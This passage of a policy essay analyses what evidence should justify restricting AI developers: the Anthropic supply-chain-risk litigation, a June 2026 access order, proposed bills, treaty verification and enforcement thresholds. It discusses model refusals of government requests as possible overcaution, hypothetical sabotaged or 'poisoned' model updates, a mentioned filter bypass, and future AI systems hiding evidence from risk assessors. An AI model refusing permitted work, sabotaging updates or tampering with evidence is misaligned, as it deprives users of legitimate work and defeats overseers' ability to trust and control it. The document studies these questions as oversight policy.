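Neither definition includes a risk threshold. Each covers a "risk" that someone "may" do something, and in principle that risk could be very small. The outcome therefore depended heavily on which acts each definition covered.

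Lin read the older statute as covering covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open refusal to accept a contract term. The government argued that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin called this an "inferential leap" and found no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage, even if she gave the Pentagon as much deference as possible.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the newer statute. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the majority's reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive, and "deny" to mean "to decline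 to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain requests manipulates the model so as to deny its use. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought them irrelevant.

Almost any malicious sabotage is also a manipulation in this sense, so manipulation must be at least as probable as sabotage, and it may be far more probable. For example, the chance that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a model for the military might be one in a thousand, while the chance that some future version would refuse a lawful military request because of how Anthropic had trained it might be nine in ten. Someone who accepted both figures could agree with both courts. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

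Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the newer statute was also aimed at deception and subversion. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. If she is right, the Pentagon had little to predict, because Anthropic had openly said what it would do. It was still uncertain whether that conduct would harm national security, and the majority largely left that question to Hegseth. British courts made a similar division in control order cases, examining a suspect's conduct more closely than the need for the order.

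The wording gives the majority some support. Congress had the older definition available in 2018 but chose "any person" over "an adversary" and "manipulate" over "subvert". It also attached "maliciously" to only one of the acts on the list. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

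### What counted as evidence

The government first told Lin's court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic responded with unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. A week after making the original claim, Michael filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from future versions. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

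Lin was not persuaded because the military and its contractors test each new version and decide when to install it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the Pentagon could not keep using old models that were "trapped in amber", so it would always depend on how Anthropic had trained the next one. The majority is right about that dependence, but it exists with every supplier of such models, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

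Anthropic differed from its competitors only in its public quarrel over contract terms, which is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 would sabotage its product, and saboteurs are three times as likely as honest suppliers to argue publicly about contract terms. A public argument then raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But saboteurs might well avoid attention, in which case a public argument would lower the probability.

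Under Kaplan's formula, even a very small probability of sabotage could justify excluding a supplier. If leaving a saboteur in place is 1,000 times as bad as excluding an honest supplier, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and the formula would justify excluding any supplier that argues with the Pentagon. Requiring an articulable basis prevents this, because officials must point to something that connects the particular supplier with sabotage, however bad sabotage would be. The Entity List rule also requires "articulable facts".

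The evidence was much stronger under the broader definition. The majority noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had considered an episode of this kind, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence. Though irrelevant to sabotage, such refusals are direct evidence that Anthropic's training can deny the government a use it wants.

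The government's behaviour is also evidence of how dangerous it thought Anthropic was. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for removing Claude, and other agencies were soon discussing how to use Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model. Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage and were punishing a critic, in breach of the First Amendment. The slow removal is weaker evidence than the email, because an agency may need months to replace a supplier it distrusts.

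The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority, in an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), observed that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon included the company in a $200 million contract during that time and acted against it only when it refused the disputed term. This shows that advocacy alone had not provoked the Pentagon, but it does not explain why officials chose this designation instead of buying from another company.

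### The duty to consider milder measures

Both statutes require a written determination that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Existing rules also restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred.

Lin found that Hegseth had declared milder measures unavailable without discussing any of them. The older statute also required him to tell Congress which ones he had considered, but he did not do so in his letters. She held that he could not apply the test merely by repeating its words.

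Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining how each contractor used Claude. The Pentagon has many contractors, so examining each one's use would have been a real burden. But looking into alternatives always takes time and money, and if that is reason enough not to do it, the duty to consider them has little force. The Pentagon also had up to 180 days before Claude was gone, and it could have examined at least the main uses in that time.

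The two statutes use the same words about milder measures, so their different definitions cannot explain why the courts reached different results on this point. The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin, citing the *Hesai* decision, held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the designation took effect. The D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed justified a hearing afterwards. On both points, the outcome depended largely on how much each court was willing to trust the Pentagon's account of its own needs.

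### The best case for each side

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that officials answerable to the public must decide how the country fights. It said a supplier that can withhold, alter, or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk for a military operation even if it intends no sabotage. If software doesn't carry out a commander's order, a principled reason for the refusal doesn't help the commander. On this view, the Pentagon, like any careful customer, didn't need proof of bad intent before changing suppliers.

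In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed the harm a mistake could do when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The harm to Anthropic may have been less contained than that, since Lin cited unrebutted evidence that the measures before her would cost the company billions of dollars in 2026.

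In its best argument, Anthropic accepted, as Lin did, that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but objected to officials labelling the company a security risk and shutting it out of other companies' military work because of a term it had negotiated openly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Henderson made the related point that whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

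The government's argument is a convincing reason to stop relying on Claude but a less convincing one for using a security statute, because a customer worried about a contract's conditions can decline to sign it. The harder cases are those where Claude is built into a contractor's product and the Pentagon has no contract with Anthropic to decline. Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem.

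Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favouring the executive. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion under the newer statute stands, even though Lin has set aside the designation under the older one.

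### An order without a published finding

The government restricted Anthropic again in June, this time because it was worried about a model's users. The government never published the order, so *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the company's statements and press reports.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. Three days after the Fable 5 release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

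The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the filters but did not disclose any specific national security finding or the legal basis for the order. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

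If Anthropic was right that other models offered the same help, the order could not have prevented much harm. For example, if four out of five attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere, the order would have prevented at most a fifth of the harm, and the probability of harm needed to justify it would be several times higher. Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, and without a published finding nobody outside the government can tell whether officials had examined it. Officials were at least not singling out Anthropic, since OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request that month, under protest.

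The order was also a very blunt response to predicted misuse. Nationality is almost useless for predicting whether someone will use a model to attack a computer network, and in practice the order restricted every American user as well.

A better defence of the order is that it was short. Anyone could have used the bypass while officials investigated, and a brief freeze on weak evidence is easier to justify than a lasting restriction. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the bypass, restored access in stages and had Fable 5 back in use worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The company could get the restriction lifted by fixing a defect that both sides could test. It had no similar way to end the supply-chain exclusion, because no test can show that a supplier is trustworthy.

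The officials' secrecy is harder to defend. They had good reason not to publish instructions for bypassing the filters, but they could have stated what harm they expected and shown the details to a judge in private, as the government does with secret evidence in detention cases. In an executive order signed a week earlier, the president had recognised the dangers of the most advanced models but had not specified who could halt one. Perez concludes that American law has not settled who may stop an AI system or on what evidence.

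Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could have, they mostly lacked legal authority when the harm was economic or social, and technical means when the harm was physical or came from an AI agent acting on its own. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often systems go unstopped, since a system stopped before it does any damage may never be recorded as an incident. But the findings suggest that a well-chosen standard of proof would achieve little for AI agents if officials had no way to stop them.

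### What the proposed laws would require

Several proposals would replace these improvised powers with a statute. They differ in who would have to prove what, and whether anyone would have to predict a developer's conduct.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would bear the burden of proof, and a judge would decide before the restriction took effect. Neither was true of the supply-chain exclusion or the June order. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic would itself be subject to the law, so it has an interest in a test that is hard for the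 government to meet.

The word "imminent" concerns when a harm will happen, not how probable it is. The test is therefore easier to meet for a model with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe next week than for one with a 40 per cent chance of causing one in two years. As with secret weapons programmes, the last safe moment to act on the second model may come well before the danger is imminent. The government would probably have failed this test on what it disclosed in June.

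The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that have any of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development. To enforce the ban on precursors, officials would have to prove that a system has a listed trait, which they could do by testing it. They would not have to show that its developer intended harm or that harm was likely.

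Congress would in effect have made the prediction itself for every such system at once, much as it does when it makes possessing a weapon a crime. If the list is clear, developers would know in advance what they may not build. But the ban would also cover systems that would never have led to anything dangerous. The magazine Reason argued in a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A general pause goes further, because it restricts every advanced developer without evidence about any of them.

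Amodei's plan falls between the two. Perez recounts that in September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints as models become more capable, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed this the same day. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that would add mandatory risk assessments and give the government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is meant to control.

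A large enough jump in a model's abilities would trigger the waiting period, so the government would not need to make a prediction about a particular company. The wait would also give evaluators time to gather evidence before the government decided whether to block anything. To block training, however, officials would have to judge a danger that does not exist yet. How well developers were protected from mistaken decisions would depend on how large the risk had to be and who had to prove it. Evaluators inside a company would at least supply evidence about that particular developer, which the Pentagon lacked when it predicted sabotage.

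Most of these rules would be hard to apply to the chip company from the earlier example. It has bought chips and hired engineers but has not trained a model, so there is no system to test for a precursor trait and nothing a court would be likely to call imminent. Amodei's plan is for companies already at the frontier, and a newcomer might have no evaluators on site. Only the general pause would clearly stop the company, and it would also stop the company's law-abiding competitors.

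## What rules would an enforcer against dangerous AI need?

A national law would not stop the chip company if it could move its chips to a country without such a law. Several writers have therefore imagined worldwide enforcement. They describe the enforcer's powers in much more detail than the evidence it would need to use them.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what would happen if someone discovered a technology that let a few people devastate civilisation. One possible protection is preventive policing that stops almost anyone from using it that way. In Bostrom's most extreme example, which he offers as an illustration and not a recommendation, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. When software detects suspicious behaviour, an officer reviews the recording and may ask the wearer to explain or send someone to investigate.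 Police arrest the wearer only if he or she ignores repeated warnings. The first responses are mild, but Bostrom does not specify how suspicious the behaviour must be to trigger them.

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, watch the whole world and control a large force of robots. Goertzel wanted it to avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This rule depends on public opinion and doesn't require evidence of danger, so a majority might approve of closing a company that it wrongly believed to be dangerous.

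### "Credible evidence"

Draft treaties come closer to a legal standard. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task), produced a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.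 Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored building.

Under this draft, inspectors may visit a suspected site based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. A country may sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre based on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. The draft defines neither phrase and sets no risk threshold, though it requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A government could read "credible evidence" as little more than reasonable suspicion.

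The procedure protects a suspect better from an inspection than from an attack. An inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, and inspectors may normally carry out at most 20 a year in each country. But each member country can decide for itself to use force, and the two powers review its decision only afterwards. Since they act by consensus, either could apparently block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks necessary for its safety. A treaty can still specify which attacks the other members must tolerate, and this one would forbid them to retaliate against an attack that met its vague conditions.

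In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, even without a treaty, by anything from hacking to strikes on data centres. They argue that this threat could deter such bids much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They want states to communicate in advance how they would escalate, and to make data centres more transparent. But each rival would judge the evidence for itself, and they list defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear or final solution.

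They also argue that a state's tolerance for the risk of losing control of an AI should stay near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That figure makes sense as a limit on the danger a developer may create, but it would be reckless to use it as a threshold for sabotage, because no large AI project could convince its rivals that its risk was so low.

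### What an enforcer could observe

Inspectors can check what chips are doing more easily than what people intend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out what someone is doing with thousands of AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation.

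In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites might train one system together. They think it would be hard to tell prohibited work from permitted work from its power use if a government was trying to hide the difference, though temporary access to the code would help.

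The technical methods can reveal little about the chip company until it switches on its chips, though an engineer might report a secret plan before then. But if the managers have not yet decided to build the prohibited system, none of the six methods can reveal that they will.

An enforcer may have little time to investigate once the chips are running. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, a company with 4,000 of them would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about three days, while the treaty gives an accused country five days to answer a question. But the limit is deliberately low, and a run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the company about nine months, which leaves time for an investigation.

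### From two signs to a probability

Suppose that 1 per cent of companies with this many chips would build the prohibited system if left alone, so the odds are 1 to 99. The regulator then learns that the chip company has bought networking equipment that a large training run needs but its declared service does not. Such purchases are ten times as common among companies that would build the system as among other companies. The regulator also learns that the company has concealed who owns its building, which is five times as common among companies that would build the system.

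Statisticians call these two numbers likelihood ratios. If the signs are independent within each group, so that having one doesn't make a company more likely to have the other, the regulator can multiply the ratios. The odds become 50 to 99, a probability of about 34 per cent.

Harmless companies that guard their trade secrets might tend to both buy the equipment and conceal the owner. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies, 100 are future builders. Eighty of the builders and 792 of the harmless companies buy the equipment, and 40 of those 80 builders also conceal the owner. The share of companies doing both that are future builders then depends on how many of the 792 harmless buyers also conceal the owner.

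| Harmless equipment buyers that also conceal the owner | Builders with both signs | Harmless companies with both signs | Probability that a company with both is a builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent signs) | 40 | 79 | 34% |
| 25% | 40 | 198 | 17% |
| 50% | 40 | 396 | 9% |

In the last row the second sign adds nothing, because among companies that bought the equipment it is equally common in builders and harmless companies. If missing a builder is nine times as bad as closing a harmless company, the threshold formula gives 10 per cent, and the regulator could close the company in the first two rows but not the third, even though it has the same two facts about the company in each. To know which row applies, it needs to have inspected many suspicious companies that turned out to be harmless. Correlation can also raise the probability, as it would if nearly all the builders that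 bought the equipment also concealed the owner.

Reassuring evidence can also be less independent than it looks. Baker and colleagues call their six methods "largely independent". Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work would each miss a secret project half the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in eight. But a small, loyal team that can keep its secret from an interviewer may also produce no whistleblowers and leave little for spies to find. In the worst case, all three always fail together and miss the project half the time.

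### When the evidence is ambiguous

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in stages. They could ask for an explanation, examine a particular site or group of staff more closely, and then demand more intrusive access, such as permission to read the company's code. In an extreme case, they could have some or all of the chips switched off while they investigate.

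Suppose an inspection would find a plan at 60 per cent of companies that are going to build the system, and would mistakenly seem to find one at 1 per cent of the others. If the initial probability is 34 per cent, finding a plan raises it to 97 per cent, and a clean inspection lowers it to 17 per cent. The inspection is clearly worth doing before deciding whether to close the company. But 17 per cent is still above a threshold of 10 per cent, so under the formula the regulator could close a company in which it had just found nothing. The rules need to settle in advance what protection a company gets after a clean inspection, such as a period free from further restrictions unless new evidence appears, because otherwise an honest company has little reason to welcome inspectors.

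Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, to deter a government from disguising one large violation as many doubtful small ones. The tactic is a real danger, but such penalties would lightly punish many innocent parties. A series of doubtful incidents is a better reason for closer inspection than for penalties, because inspection can establish whether the incidents are connected.

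### A separate standard for each measure

An enforcer could use a scale like this one, which gives the chip company more protection as the measures become harsher.

| Measure | Effect on a lawful company | What the enforcer might have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Small | Nothing, because the rule applies to everyone |
| Inspection | Some disruption and loss of privacy | Reasonable suspicion, or selection at random |
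| Limiting the links between chips | It can serve customers but not train large models | Reasonable belief that the risk exceeds a stated threshold |
| Seizing chips or closing the building | Possible ruin | Clear and convincing evidence of a plan or an attempt to build the system |
| Force in another country | Deaths and possibly war | The same, plus proof that nothing milder would work in time |

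The third measure, from Scher and Thiergart, is to give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a very slow connection to anything outside. The chips could still run an existing model and send text to customers, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. If the managers are telling the truth about selling an ordinary service, this would harm the company far less than seizure. It would still harm a company whose lawful plans include training large models.

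Such a scale can be too slow. A company that could cross a legal limit in three days might do so while officials are still arranging an inspection, so the enforcer needs a way to skip steps. Scher and colleagues allow countries to skip sanctions and other peaceful measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a phrase that could describe almost any AI project. A narrower exception would require specific evidence of urgency, such as a training run already under way or trucks arriving to move the chips, and would permit only the mildest measure that could stop the violation.

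### Orders that expire

Perez proposes emergency powers over the companies that supply computing power and host AI models. An agency could order them to stop a specified activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit the disruption to other users and state the conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the companies could get a prompt review. The American government's unpublished order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have failed the requirement to give reasons.

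The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give a developer ordered to shut down a system 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider. The government would have five days to answer, and the order would stay in force while the government reconsidered it. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Perez writes about AI systems that are already running, for which imminent harm is a sensible trigger. For a company that has not started training, that trigger would come too late, but the procedure would be easier to apply. The regulator could limit the links between the company's chips for a month on reasonable belief, but would have to meet a higher standard to continue, as in Lord Anderson's amendment on terrorism suspects.

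A rising standard of proof may work better for chips than it did for people. New evidence rarely emerged about suspects under control orders, partly because the orders left them little freedom. Chips limited to slow connections with each other still generate records of how the company uses them, and an attempt to evade the limit would be strong evidence. Switching the chips off would end those records. However, a patient company could behave well until the order expired.

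The rules must also settle who decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that the regulated company itself often judges whether it has to stop. Only two of the risk-based triggers were independent of the company: South Korea's, for imminent harm to someone's life or body, and a temporary power in Vietnam that requires a state authority to find a risk of serious harm. Perez wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and contest a developer's findings. An authority that receives credible evidence from a business using an AI system should also have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

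Some engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless a regulator or the manufacturer regularly renews their permission. An enforcer could then shut the chips down by declining to renew, without ordering the company to stop. That is useful against a company that ignores orders, but it reverses the burden of proof. An official could close a lawful business by doing nothing, so a refusal to renew should require the same reasons and evidence as an order.

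### Waiting for an overt act

Requiring an overt act gives the company a fair chance to stay within the law, but buying chips is too innocent to count as one. Scher and colleagues' draft would solve this by creating earlier offences, such as keeping a large cluster outside a registered building, moving chips without notice and refusing an inspection. An honest company could easily avoid all of these.

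The draft goes further and presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the enforcer doesn't have to prove a secret purpose. But a university that underestimated the size of a training run would then count as trying to build something that could kill everyone. The presumption is reasonable grounds for halting the run and asking questions, but it is a dangerous basis for an air strike. The university should at least be able to rebut it.

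Rules about chips also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of about 4 × 10²² operations could achieve what now takes 10²⁴. The enforcer would have to keep lowering its limits, which would outlaw more and more ordinary activity, or stop the research behind the improvement. Scher and colleagues choose to restrict the research, and propose verifying the restrictions by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. The enforcer would then again face the difficulty of judging what people intend.

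### A licence for everyone

Licensing reduces the need to single out particular developers. Under the draft treaty, any developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must submit its code and data and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Because the rule applies to honest and dishonest companies alike, being subject to it doesn't mark a company as a suspect.

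Licensing also imposes a cost on every honest developer. In the first example of the 1,000 chip buyers, the regulator's prediction method restricted 98 of the 980 harmless companies. Suppose those restrictions were closures. Licensing all 980 would do the same total harm if a licence cost each company a tenth as much as being closed. In general, licensing does less harm when the cost of a licence, as a fraction of the cost of closure, is smaller than the share of harmless companies the method would wrongly close. The fewer it would wrongly close, the less a licence can cost before licensing does more harm. Even when the total harm is equal, licensing has the advantage of spreading the cost over every company instead of ruining a few.

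Under a licensing rule, the burden of proof falls on the developer. If nobody knows how to show that a type of AI is safe, the rule amounts to a ban on it. Scher and colleagues think this is true of the most advanced systems, and their draft explicitly bans them. For smaller training runs, the draft lets either country's inspectors refuse approval without giving reasons, so China could block an American company's harmless project for commercial advantage, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese company. Requiring inspectors to give reasons and allowing appeals would make this harder.

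Licensing does not detect companies that never apply, so the enforcer still has to choose which buildings to search for unlicensed work, and will probably use predictions to choose. A mistaken prediction would lead the enforcer to search a lawful company, not close it.

### Would a better predictor justify a lower bar?

A guardian AI might predict what companies will do far better than any human official, but that alone is not a reason to lower the risk threshold. If 10 per cent is the right threshold for an ordinary regulator, it is also right for a more accurate one, because the threshold formula depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake, and a needless closure does the same harm whoever orders it.

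A better predictor gives more companies a probability near zero or near 100 per cent, so fewer harmless ones exceed the threshold. But when very few companies will go on to build dangerous AI, even an excellent predictor may flag more harmless companies than dangerous ones.

Greater accuracy weakens the argument that standards should be strict because officials exaggerate small risks. If a guardian AI had shown that its 5 per cent forecasts came true 5 per cent of the time, its designers could drop the extra margin that protects people from human exaggeration. But the case for requiring an overt act would remain, because it does not rest on accuracy alone. Better observation can also be a reason to act later. An enforcer that can detect a training run within an hour and stop it has less need to seize chips a year in advance.

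### Checking forecasts that nobody can test

An enforcer that closes every company it considers dangerous will never learn which of them would have built a dangerous AI system. It can still test its predictor on existing facts that an inspection would reveal, such as whether a building contains unregistered chips or a prohibited training run. Before each inspection, the enforcer could record the predicted probability of finding either one. Inspectors would also have to visit some buildings rated as safe to discover the violations that the predictor misses.

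Showing that a predictor has a low error rate takes many inspections. The draft treaty normally allows 20 inspections in a country each year. Even if all 20 confirmed the predictor's forecasts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. After five such years, it could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

Finding hidden chips is also easier than forecasting a decision that managers have not yet made. To test such forecasts, the enforcer must leave some companies free to decide. Among companies close to its threshold, it could choose at random which to close and which to leave open with slow links between their chips. This would be safe only if the limit on link speed worked. If an open company tried to get around the limit, that would be some evidence of what the closed companies might have done, although the open company might have had a less dangerous aim.

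The enforcer could also test the predictor on past cases, such as Cold War nuclear programmes, using only the information available at the time. An AI may do well on these because its training data included the outcomes. Baker and colleagues recommend hiring teams to try to defeat verification methods, and the enforcer could have such teams run secret mock violations alongside equally secretive lawful projects for the predictor to tell apart. Success would show that it can recognise the kinds of violation its testers thought of.

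The last step, from a prohibited system to a catastrophe, has no track record, and none of these tests covers it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend a margin of safety, which means acting before the best estimate reaches the danger level. Vars and Jellema would use a margin in the opposite direction, to protect people from detention based on uncertain predictions.

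Either end of a risk estimate can be the right one to use, depending on the measure. If the plausible risk from a company runs from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the enforcer could use the top of the range to decide whether to inspect the company, since an unnecessary inspection does little harm, and the bottom to decide whether to close it. The enforcer should not give extra weight to a predictor's views about catastrophe because of its excellent record on companies, since it may correctly predict that a company will build a system but misjudge what the system will do.

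Companies will also adapt to the tests. Suppose future builders learn that the regulator watches for networking equipment, and the share that openly buy it falls from 80 per cent to 16, while 8 per cent of harmless companies still do. The sign's likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2, and the probability that a company showing both independent signs is a builder drops from 34 per cent to 9. If the regulator kept using the old figure, most of the companies it closed would be harmless, and it would miss most of the builders. The enforcer could publish exactly what it prohibits but keep its search criteria secret, so that companies can obey the law without learning how to look innocent. A government could still set up harmless but suspicious sites to use up the enforcer's 20 inspections, and a company might plant false evidence against a competitor.

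AI makes deception easier. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that future AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while being very good at hiding evidence. The policy therefore requires very high standards of evidence. Perez considers this a poor response, because a high standard does not help if an AI has tampered with the evidence. One AI would find it harder to control power meters, shipping records and conversations with engineers all at once. Some inspections should also be random, since a company cannot avoid those by learning what the predictor looks for.
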